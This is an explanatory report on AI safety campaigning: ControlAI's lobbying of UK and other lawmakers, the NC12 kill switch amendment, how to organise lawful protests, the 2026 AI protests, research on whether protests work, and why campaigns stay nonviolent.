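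If the Michigan effect held in Congress, contacting 50 undecided members would gain about six votes, but that is probably too optimistic. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents around 3,300 people, while a member of the US House represents more than 760,000, so a handful of emails is a much larger share of what the New Hampshire member hears. Anti-bullying and smoke-free workplace bills also have moderate stakes, whereas a bill to halt frontier AI would set a lawmaker against a very rich industry and quite possibly the president and party leaders. Finally, all three experiments concerned measures already heading for a vote, which most AI bills never reach.

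*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four later field experiments in two state legislatures, none of which found an effect. These experiments tested lobbying more generally, not just messages from constituents, but they are a reason to suspect that the earlier estimates were too high.

Many lawmakers have not yet taken a position on AI and may have little idea what their voters think about it. Information from constituents should matter most in these conditions, which gives AI campaigners an advantage. Even so, contact seems more likely to win a cosponsor for a modest bill than a vote for a ban.

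### ControlAI's method

ControlAI's British campaign depends mainly on professional staff. Under what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, they take each politician through five steps:

1. **Outreach.** Staff write to lawmakers they have never met and ask for a meeting.
2. **Briefing.** Usually two advisers explain the risk of extinction to the politician, in those words.
3. **Signature.** They ask the politician to put their name to a short statement.
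4. **Public statement.** They encourage supporters to speak about the risk in public.
5. **Parliamentary action.** Supporters raise the issue through debates, amendments and bills.

According to García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, just over a third of the politicians ControlAI had briefed by mid-May 2025 were MPs. A similar share were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

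The statement is milder than ControlAI's own demand for a ban. Signatories agree that leading figures have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the statement describes as an existing government promise, so an MP from the governing party can sign fairly comfortably. Because the statement doesn't call for a ban, its 125 signatories would not necessarily vote for one.

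The fullest account of ControlAI's results is an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community. By 5 May 2026, after sixteen months, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Its staff had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. About three of its 9 to 15 staff worked full time on British politicians.

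About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. This is an impressive rate for such an unfamiliar subject, but it applies only to those who agreed to meet, who were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. According to Andrea, ControlAI began by approaching every lawmaker. Westminster alone has about 1,400, so at most around one in nine accepted.

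The rate doesn't account for all the signatures either. At that rate, 160 meetings with one new politician each would have produced about 78 signatures. Some of the other 47 or so signatories signed by email or before their briefing started, and some meetings may have included several politicians.

ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. One was apparently the debate on 8 January. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened it by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. A month earlier, an MP opening a debate on AI safety had thanked two people from another campaign group, PauseAI, for their help and urged colleagues to read its briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Both groups approach the same few hundred politicians,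 so neither can be sure which of them changed a particular politician's mind.

### What citizens added

ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza credits these emails with roughly 5 to 10 signatures, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

If each email takes five minutes, a signature requires between about 80 and 170 hours of citizens' time. Three staff members working for sixteen months secured perhaps 118 signatures. That is about nine working days, or around 70 hours, per signature, not counting the time of colleagues who ran the website and dealt with the media. Staff were more efficient, though by less than it appears from the raw numbers, and the citizens were unpaid.

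The estimate of 5 to 10 covers only direct effects. A politician who has had thirty emails about AI may be more willing to accept a meeting, and ControlAI would then attribute the signature to the briefing. But some of the politicians who signed after getting emails might have signed anyway. ControlAI could separate these effects by mobilising constituencies in a random order. For now, the British record is good evidence that skilled briefings work, but weak evidence for or against the effect of constituent pressure. Most of the emails went out after mid-2025, so they can't explain the campaign's early success.

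### Comparison with eight other British campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. The annual rates below are simple averages.

| Campaign | Support gained | Period | Lawmakers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 signed a statement | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 signed | 16 months | 70 |
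| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers backed its Climate and Nature Bill | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs backed a referendum on the EU | 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs signed a motion for a climate law | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 signed letters against net zero policies | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs joined at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
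| Results UK | More than 375 belong to its parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors signed a pledge | 2 months | – |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters made a pledge | 12 months | – |

The last two campaigns were not recruiting members of national or devolved legislatures, so we can learn almost nothing about ControlAI from their numbers. Dividing Results UK's figure by 40 years is not a fair measure of its work either, because it was trying to maintain relationships rather than collect signatures quickly.

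Zero Hour is a better comparison because it is also a small campaign that asks individual politicians to back a position. ControlAI has gained supporters about twice as fast overall, but the gap is smaller at Westminster, where it has gained 70 a year against Zero Hour's 45. Among MPs, the two rates are the same. ControlAI's Westminster supporters divide almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs in five and a half years also come to 35 a year. ControlAI's whole lead therefore comes from peers, who have less power than MPs over what becomes law, and from members of devolved legislatures, who have no vote on bills at Westminster.

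Zero Hour's average includes later years, when its easiest recruits had presumably already signed, and ControlAI could slow down in the same way. But Zero Hour also had a large advantage at the start because Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. According to lgonza, when ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Matching Zero Hour's pace among MPs from that position is an achievement, though the issue's novelty may have helped, since the parties had no settled position on superintelligence for an MP to contradict.

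The comparison with The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, should worry ControlAI's supporters. Signing a parliamentary motion is easy, but these motions lapse at the end of each session, so most of the campaign's 412 signatures probably came within about eighteen months, a rate of roughly 275 a year. Some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and eighteen months after the launch the government announced a climate bill, which became law in 2008. The campaign had the support of more than 100 Friends of the Earth staff, and the public already accepted the problem. Still, it is the clearest success among the campaigns compared here, and it was built on constituents' letters.

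lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a difficult one for politicians, on a level with Zero Hour's. This is debatable, because Zero Hour asks them to back a specific bill. The assessment also concludes that ControlAI deserves more money, and its writers are not independent, since Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI. They also gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. They disclosed all of this and invited criticism, which is to their credit. A less friendly assessor might have chosen different campaigns or put more weight on laws than on signatures.

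### The kill switch amendment

The campaign's most concrete result so far is an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which ControlAI had helped to draft. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other MPs as sponsors: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

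NC12 would have let the government take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The powers would have applied only if AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. Operators could have gone to the High Court over a shutdown. The clause was weaker than the phrase "kill switch" suggests, because it said only that regulations "may" create the shutdown powers, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to create them.

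The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Sobel argued for NC12 but said he would not push it to a vote (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when national security is at risk, and that such an order could require one of them to isolate an AI model. He encouraged Sobel and his allies to keep working with the government. MPs voted on three other changes that day and rejected each by at least 84 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. NC12 would almost certainly have lost too. Sobel avoided a recorded defeat by not seeking a vote, but this also meant supporters could not see which signatories would vote for NC12.

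The bill then moved to the House of Lords, and Sobel urged peers in a PoliticsHome article to take up the kill switch in the autumn. UK Parliament lists amendments for the Lords' Grand Committee in early September. That committee doesn't hold votes, so peers who wanted to force a vote against the government's wishes would have to wait for a later stage.

Sobel later presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drawn up, in the weeks before Senator Sanders introduced his American ban. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support.

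ControlAI has found the government's support hardest to get. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the published records leave out a lot. ControlAI will have to persuade ministers or recruit many more MPs, because the 46 or so who have signed make up only 7% of the Commons and can't outvote a government that prefers its own bill.

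### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI is now trying the same method abroad with very small teams. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Parliament then held hearings on AI risk, where ControlAI staff testified along with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. ControlAI says its work led to the hearings. Ishual's account of leading that work suggests that an unusually qualified person can achieve a lot alone, but results that depend on such a person are harder to copy. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. In March 2026, Andrea reported that the number of lawmakers briefed across the two countries had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

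Progress in the United States looks different from progress in Britain because the first meeting is usually with an aide. In about nine months, ControlAI staff equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. ControlAI now also invites Americans to join local Citizens Chapters. If chapter members regularly visit district offices, they could provide the constituent pressure that the British campaign mostly did without.

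The AI Kill Switch Act is the American bill that most resembles NC12. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with a Republican colleague, and his office lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. Lieu was the only legislator who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI briefed anybody, so the group can't claim to have persuaded him that the danger is real, but it can help find the bill more cosponsors.

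## Holding protests and what research shows about them

A protest puts a demand in front of officials, companies, journalists and passers-by at once, whereas a lawmaker can keep a constituent's letter private. But a protest takes weeks to prepare, and the public can see if turnout is poor.

### Planning a lawful protest

The organiser begins by deciding what the protest is for, because a crowd that serves one purpose may not serve another. Twenty people with a striking picture may get into a local newspaper, but they won't convince a senator that the whole state is worried, and they won't recruit anyone in an empty business park.

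The target of a protest should be somebody who can grant the demand. AI groups often protest at company offices, where photographers get a recognisable logo and the protest may reach employees who share the group's fears. But a company can't sign a treaty. The organisers of a march in Paris on 14 November wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to stop the AI arms race, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*. They therefore planned a route from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They chose the last Saturday before the two leaders were due to meet at a summit in China. They also published a two-hour timetable, with a rally at each of the three stops, so latecomers could look up where to join.

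The group should settle the legal position before it announces a route. The usual rules differ by country:

| Place | Usual rule |
|---|---|
| England and Wales | For a march, give the police written notice at least six clear days ahead, with the date, time, route and an organiser's name and address. A rally that stays in one place usually needs no notice, though some squares require the owner's permission |
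| France | Declare the protest to the authorities between three and fifteen clear days ahead |
| United States | Each city sets its own rules. A picket that leaves room on the pavement usually needs no permit, but a march in the road, a stage or a loudspeaker often does |

Police can often set conditions on a protest, and governments change these rules, so a group should check with the local police or city office before each one. It should also find out who owns the site. Parts of the area around King's Cross in London, where Google DeepMind has offices, are a private estate, and security guards there can ask protesters to leave even if the police have no objection.

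Stewards keep a march together, help people across roads, look after anyone who falls ill and talk to the police so that nobody else has to. One for every 30 to 50 people is a sensible starting point, or six to ten for a march of 300. They need clothing that stands out and one another's phone numbers, and they need to know who can end the event early. The organiser should also tell them what to do if someone arrives with a different plan, such as blocking a door.

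Speakers should be few and brief, and they should all know the demand. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes how a compère at the London march of 28 February warmed up the crowd at each stop and then handed over to guests. One guest, Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A guest like that can bring in people who would never come to hear about extinction, but a journalist who heard only her speech might not have learned what the marchers were demanding. The compère can prevent this by repeating the demand in the same words at every stop.

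Journalists need a reason to come that day, the best time to get a picture, and the phone number of someone who will be there and answer. The media volunteer can send these two or three days ahead and again on the morning of the protest, then send photographs and a crowd figure within an hour of the end. The picture matters a great deal. The giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front of the 5 December march through London appear in reports from two continents.

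Finally, everyone who comes should leave with something to do next. Pull The Plug, a British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, did this well in December. Three days before the march, it invited supporters to make placards and eat free food at the same time as its London group's regular meeting, so that newcomers could meet some members first. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* also lists pay-what-you-can bus places and a public assembly at four o'clock, when the march was due to end. The form in Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asks for a postcode and what kind of work the person would like to do, such as outreach, fundraising or running a university event. Organisers can then ring people the following week with a suitable task.

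### Counting the crowd

Organisers have a reason to exaggerate turnout, but one inflated figure can lose them the trust of a reporter they will need again. Two volunteers with hand counters can measure a march by standing at a narrow point, counting everyone who passes and averaging their totals. Hunter photographed the San Francisco march of 11 July crossing the Fourth Street Bridge on its way from OpenAI to Anthropic, and a bridge is an ideal place to count. A volunteer can estimate the size of a standing crowd by multiplying its area by its density. A loose crowd has about one person per square metre, so a rally that fills 10 metres by 15 metres holds roughly 150 people.

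The group should also make clear what it has counted. About 300 people attended the February march in London at its peak, while Pull The Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. Both figures can be right, because people come and go. But if the organisers had announced 300 for February and then 500 for an identical event in the summer, attendance would have appeared to grow by two-thirds when it had not changed. Publishing both figures every time is the simplest way to avoid this.

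### The AI protests of 2026

The largest recorded AI safety protest this year was a PauseAI rally on 21 November, which drew around 1,000 people according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Mills also reports hundreds at the London march two weeks later. The figure of 1,000 is less reliable than counts by reporters who were in the crowd, because Mills writes for a small news website and the number is suspiciously round. A week earlier, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on an AFP journalist. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, covered a PauseAI UK protest at the gates of Downing Street in September.

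| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February | London | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the day by the organisers' count | Slow down AI development | Transformer |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco | Hundreds | An end to the race between AI companies | Hunter |
| Tuesday 15 September | London | – | Government action to stop the next generation of AI | Foot |
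| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco, outside the Dreamforce conference | About two dozen | An end to the race | Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October | 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen outside OpenAI in San Francisco | A freeze on AI development | KQED |
| Saturday 14 November | San Francisco, with marches also planned for Paris, New York and Washington | About 150 in San Francisco | An American-Chinese treaty against superintelligence | Skai.gr |
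| Saturday 21 November | – | Around 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI | Mills |
| Saturday 5 December | London | Hundreds | Regulation and democratic control of AI | Mills |

San Francisco's crowds seem to shrink sharply between July and October and then partly recover, but much of this is due to the day of the week. Every crowd known to have passed 100 people gathered on a Saturday, and both crowds of two dozen gathered on a working day. The Dreamforce protest had to follow the conference's dates, and a walkout has to take place when people would otherwise be at work or in class. But a group that mainly wants a large crowd should choose a weekend.

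For the October walkout, Irreplaceable let anyone host a local event through its website. This spread the walkout quickly but left hosts to count attendance at their own events. If all 50 sites had drawn as many people as the one outside OpenAI, the total would have been about 1,200, but the true figure could be much higher or lower.

British turnout has grown. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that its first protest, in 2023, drew only two people, including him. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen, far fewer than the February march. But Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days in September. Even if all 1,000 people at the 21 November protest came from that group, at least 19 out of every 20 who signed up did not attend.

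Other causes connected with AI draw far larger crowds. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes protests in the Philippines against a planned manufacturing and data hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Farmers, students and activists there fear it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. These protests are not about frontier AI, and the protesters might oppose a steelworks just as strongly. But the protests do suggest that people turn out more readily when they can see which land, water and homes a project will take, and campaigners against superintelligence can't show them such specific losses.

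### Press coverage and official responses

Small AI protests have received surprisingly wide coverage. An AFP report on a protest by 150 people in San Francisco reached readers in Greece and explained what the protesters wanted and why. It defined superintelligence and quoted Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, explaining that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026) described the December march from the BBC's offices to Downing Street for readers of Telugu, a language of southern India. Even one person can attract a reporter. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) covered a hunger striker outside Anthropic.

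The coverage varies more in quality than in reach. Torrez summed up the Dreamforce rally as people expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence", a description broad enough to include minor complaints about chatbots. Kumar reported fears about jobs and inequality, which were among the march's themes but are very different from the fear of extinction. A group should therefore check whether reports state its demand, as well as counting them.

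Nobody has shown that a company or government changed course because of any of these protests. The marches of 14 November are the easiest to compare with what followed, because the marchers asked two named people to do one thing that week. Five days later, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's position was the opposite of what the marchers wanted. Xi's was closer, but China had been calling for international cooperation on AI for years, so the marchers can't reasonably take credit. It would also be harsh to judge the marches a failure, since hardly any protest changes a president's foreign policy in five days.

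San Francisco and Oakland approved temporary moratoriums on new data centres in October. Protesters outside OpenAI that month carried signs about water and data centres, but the cities had their own concerns about electricity, noise and pollution. Even so, a city council can decide on a building permit within weeks, which makes it a more promising target for a small protest than a summit.

### How researchers use rain

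A protest's effect is hard to measure, partly because protests tend to occur where and when people already care. In the surge that Foot described in September, alarming news came first, then thousands of people signed up, and then campaigners went to Downing Street. A researcher who compared public opinion before and after that fortnight would probably find more concern and might credit the protest, although much of the change had happened before it.

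An ideal experiment would hold protests in places chosen at random. Nobody has done this, so researchers look for a natural experiment, in which chance does the choosing. Rain is useful because it keeps people at home and has nothing to do with their politics. The method has three steps. Researchers first compare places that had the same likelihood of rain on the day of a national protest but different actual weather. They then measure how many fewer people protested where it rained. Finally, they compare later votes or opinions in the wet and dry places. The effect of each protester is:

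*effect per protester = (votes in dry places − votes in wet places) ÷ (protesters in dry places − protesters in wet places)*

If dry counties had 100 more protesters on average and later gave a party 1,200 more votes, each additional protester would account for 12 votes. Most of those would come from other people the protest had mobilised or persuaded.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues applied this method to the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, when hundreds of thousands of Americans protested against taxes and government spending. In counties where it rained that day, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections was about 1.6 percentage points lower (probably between 0.2 and 2.9). Each additional protester brought the Republicans about 12.6 votes (probably between roughly 4 and 21). People in dry counties were also 5.7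 points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly.

The Tea Party's rallies did not appear to reduce the number of votes for Democrats. This suggests that they worked by mobilising sympathetic people who might otherwise have stayed at home, and converted few opponents.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow applied the method to the riots that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Places with more rain that month had less violence. Wasow estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic share among white voters in that year's presidential election by around 5.6 points, though the margin of error runs from less than 1 point to more than 10. He also found that the Democratic vote was 1.6% to 2.5% higher in counties near nonviolent protests. For that result he compared counties that were similar in other ways instead of using rainfall, and peaceful protesters may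 have been most active in counties that were already moving towards the Democrats. Campaigners who cite the paper as experimental proof that peaceful protest works are therefore relying on weaker evidence than the paper offers on violent protest.

### What could be wrong with the rain studies

Rain is a good substitute for random choice only if it affects votes through the protest alone. Researchers can test this by repeating the calculation with rain on days without a protest. Madestam and colleagues tried 627 other dates in April, and hardly any produced an effect as large as the real one. They also found that rain in April 2009 did not predict votes in 2008, before the rallies.

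A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests fared much worse. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios reported that the protests raised the Democratic vote. They also checked the weather in nine periods without the protests, and in six of them it appeared to affect the election too. One of these periods, a month before the protests began, gave almost the same result as the protest period. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest this is because a wet June often follows a wet April. That is possible, but until somebody confirms it, their result is weak evidence that the protests changed any votes.

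A second difficulty is that a storm in one county usually soaks its neighbours too, so the study's 2,758 counties amount to far fewer independent cases. Madestam and colleagues adjusted for this, and their tests on other dates suggest that the adjustment mostly worked but left the result looking slightly more certain than it was.

Committed activists also turn out in the rain, so the method measures the effect of the protesters who stay home when it's wet. And because it compares counties with each other, it can't detect an effect that reaches wet and dry counties alike. If a march in Washington leads the national news, people in both see the same report. AI groups often protest mainly to get into the news, so the method would miss much of the effect they intend.

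The most convincing of these studies concerns the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy found that people in places where it had rained that day were somewhat less supportive of environmental spending in surveys years later. A decade later, those places also had more birth defects, which pollution can cause. Rain on the days around Earth Day predicted neither result. The evidence on pollution itself is weaker, because only one of the five pollutants they examined, carbon monoxide, showed a clear change.

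### What the reviews conclude

James Özden and Sam Glover wrote the review that AI campaigners cite most often, published in 2022 by Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest movements. Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism, later checked it against the natural experiments. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, written for people who fund or run animal campaigns, reaches a more cautious conclusion.

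| Outcome | Social Change Lab | Dickens | Animal Charity Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shifts of 2 to 5%; medium confidence | About 1.6 points when he pooled three studies of peaceful protests | Little direct evidence for animal causes |
| Public opinion | Shifts of up to 10%; medium confidence | Changes of around 5 points; moderate support | Mixed, and often negative at first |
| Media and public debate | Protests can have an influence; medium confidence | Plausible, though no natural experiment tests it | Promising |
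| Policy | Mixed evidence; low confidence | Not tested | Too little evidence to rely on |

Dickens had donated to PauseAI US and said he would prefer to find that protests work. He thought there was a 90% chance that they work in at least some settings, but he was only about 75% confident in his own pooled analysis. He agreed with Social Change Lab's main findings but thought it had treated several studies too generously. For instance, it took the Black Lives Matter result as proof of cause and effect and described Wasow's comparison of similar counties as close to an experiment.

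Dickens also tested how much unpublished studies might change his results. Because studies that find no effect are harder to publish, he added an imaginary one for each real study. His estimate for votes fell from 1.6 points to 0.8, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The test is severe, since it assumes that half of all studies are missing, but it shows how much the case for protest depends on three studies, one of which measured opinion instead of votes.

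Another critic objected that Social Change Lab had set its confidence levels by counting studies in favour, with seven or more labelled "strong". If enough people study a useless tactic, some will find an effect by luck. Özden replied that the review had looked for studies on both sides and that all five on voting had found some positive effect, which was very unlikely by chance. This reasonably answers the objection about luck, but it doesn't account for unpublished results.

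Animal Charity Evaluators based its assessment mainly on surveys and experiments about protests for animals, and their results are less encouraging. In Britain and Australia, people who read about a vegan protest thought worse of vegans and defended eating meat more, whether or not the protest was disruptive. After activists disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023, people who had heard about it had more negative attitudes towards animals. Six months later that link had disappeared, while press coverage, donations and sign-ups for the activists' group had risen sharply. Animal Charity Evaluators has low to moderate confidence in its assessment, and says its doubts are not evidence that protests fail.

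All three agree that protests can attract attention, that nonviolence is safer and that evidence of their effect on policy is limited. They differ partly because they asked different questions. Social Change Lab wanted to know what protests can achieve at their best, so it concentrated on unusually influential movements. Animal Charity Evaluators has to advise groups that will mostly run ordinary protests. The causes differ as well. A vegan protest criticises what most of its audience eats, and people who feel accused tend to defend themselves. People watching a march to stop companies building superintelligence would have to change much less in their own lives, though someone who relies on AI at work may still feel threatened.

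### Whether the findings apply to small crowds

The Tea Party figure of 12.6 votes per protester gives implausible results when applied directly to AI protests. The two dozen people outside OpenAI in October would have moved about 300 votes, and the 150 who came in November about 1,900. The Tea Party rallies were different because they took place in hundreds of towns on one day, local groups grew out of them, and a major party on the ballot wanted their supporters. In Britain and the United States, voters convinced by an AI protest have no large party to vote for on that issue.

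Protests can have a small effect on voting even when there is a natural party for sympathetic voters to support. Social Change Lab followed climate protests for two years in Britain, Sweden and Germany, which all have an established green party. It found that the protests raised the intention to vote for greener parties by between 0.19 and 0.79 points.

Every natural experiment also involved large, national protests in the United States for causes that already had many supporters. Social Change Lab mostly looked at movements with at least 1,000 active participants, and Özden has acknowledged that almost no one has studied small protests, so nobody knows what a crowd of 50 achieves. Its effect on votes could be proportionally smaller, or zero if people notice only crowds above a certain size.

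Small protests may achieve more than you would expect from their size. The first protests about an issue are more newsworthy than later ones. When Sam Altman spoke at University College London in May 2023, the day after meeting the prime minister, many news outlets covered a small protest outside. Journalists were already writing about AI that week and could use the protesters to show the other side. A group with 30 members can often find such an occasion, even though it could not gather a crowd of 100,000.

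An organiser of a small protest can reasonably hope for press coverage, a few recruits and practice for volunteers, but would be unwise to promise donors or members that the protest will change votes.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

The closest precedent in technology is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Its members opposed rich companies and a technology that governments saw as a source of growth, and they had no disaster to point to.

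In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of GM technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned GM crops in 1997, even though European regulators had approved them. The British supermarket chain Iceland stopped using GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five countries refused to allow any new approvals, which effectively led to a moratorium of several years. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on around 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

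Many of the protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. The campaign seems to have succeeded without any march of tens of thousands of people in those years, so small, inventive protests can be part of a winning campaign.

It is much less clear how much the campaigners contributed. Mad cow disease became a national scandal in Britain in March 1996, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. Both made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to animals, though neither had anything to do with the safety of GM food. Newspapers became more hostile at the same time. Campaigners were ready to take advantage, and nobody can say what would have happened without them. People also remember this case because the campaigners won, and a fair test would include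 similar campaigns that failed.

AI campaigners have some of the same advantages as the GM campaign. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the reports of AI agents hacking companies increased sign-ups in September, much as mad cow disease helped the GM campaign. AI campaigners also have more political allies than in 2023, when hardly any politician supported a pause. But Senator Sanders's bill and ControlAI's signatories still amount to far less political support than the GM campaign had in the late 1990s, when Green ministers sat in several European governments.

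In other respects AI is a harder target than GM food. Shoppers would miss almost nothing about GM food, so supermarkets lost little by dropping it, whereas many people use AI every day and would notice losing it. A single European country could keep GM crops out of its fields on its own, but a ban on superintelligence would need rival powers to agree. A few determined governments could also block GM approvals for the whole European Union. American states have no such power over one another, and a company that dislikes California's rules can train its models in Texas.

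The GM campaigners were also good at naming a culprit. They called Monsanto "Monsatan", while AI protesters have often used slogans about probabilities, such as a 10% chance of extinction being too high. Research on social movements suggests that people are more likely to act when they see an injustice and somebody responsible for it than when they hear an estimate of risk. The October protesters did this well with signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". However, AI safety campaigners have sympathisers inside the companies, which the GM campaigners did not have at Monsanto, and a slogan that treats every employee as a villain could drive them away.

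### Holly Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US's protests, thinks studies like these should change her approach only slightly. In her reply to Dickens, she argued that they define a protest's aims and impacts too narrowly. A protest can widen the range of opinions people feel able to express, in many ways that counting votes would miss. It also shows commitment, because it is hard to persuade people to turn up, and she believes this helps to build a movement even when few people come. She compared asking whether protests work to asking whether persuasive writing works. Everyone can remember a piece that changed their mind, but the evidence about writing in general might still be thin.

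Elmore is right about the limits of the research. The rain studies can't detect effects that spread through national news, and none measured whether protesters later became organisers. But she also said that she wouldn't have taken the studies much to heart if they had found little effect, or a huge one. That gives a volunteer no way to decide between spending a Saturday at a protest and spending it ringing constituents. Groups could easily check some of the benefits she describes on a small scale, for example by recording how many newcomers at a protest attend the next meeting. Elmore has acknowledged that she may have emphasised protests too much.

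## Disruptive protest and keeping a campaign nonviolent

Holly Elmore's protests stay within the law, and two PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, thought that made them too weak. The two men wanted to break the law openly, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Elmore as saying "I kicked them out." In 2024 they founded StopAI, whose history includes a criminal trial and a frightening dispute with Kirchner.

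### From marches to violence

| Action | What it involves | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | Marching, picketing or leafleting within the rules | The protesters, in time |
| Civil disobedience | Openly breaking a law without violence, usually in readiness to accept the penalty | The target's business, and the protesters who risk jail |
| Hunger strike | Refusing food, usually legally, until somebody grants a demand | The striker |
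| Property damage | Breaking, burning or defacing things | The owner, and anyone nearby |
| Violence | Attacking people or threatening to | The victims |

Groups disagree about which tactics are acceptable. PauseAI and StopAI both count property damage as violence, but PauseAI rejects all illegal action, while StopAI considers blocking a door peaceful. Counting property damage as violence is sensible, because a fire in an empty building can kill a firefighter, and few newspaper readers will care that the arsonist meant to harm only the building. A blockade can also be dangerous if it traps people inside, and PauseAI US specifically objects to obstructing exits.

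### Why fear of extinction draws people to stronger tactics

Wynd Kaufmyn taught computer science in San Francisco for more than 40 years before becoming a StopAI organiser. In November 2025 she said that she and her fellow defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. KQED quoted her as saying, "Imagine if you believed that." On that timetable, a campaign aimed at the 2028 elections may come too late, and a fortnight in jail is a minor sacrifice. Some of the movement's opponents extend this reasoning to taunt activists, saying that anyone who truly believed in the danger would be bombing AI companies.

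This reasoning leaves out whether the tactic would work. An attack on one executive would leave the company, its staff and its competitors in place. Campaigners also warn that violence would discredit everyone who raises the same concern, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a security matter, with less public oversight and less cooperation between countries. Someone who expects disaster soon has even more reason to avoid violence, because the movement would have no time to recover.

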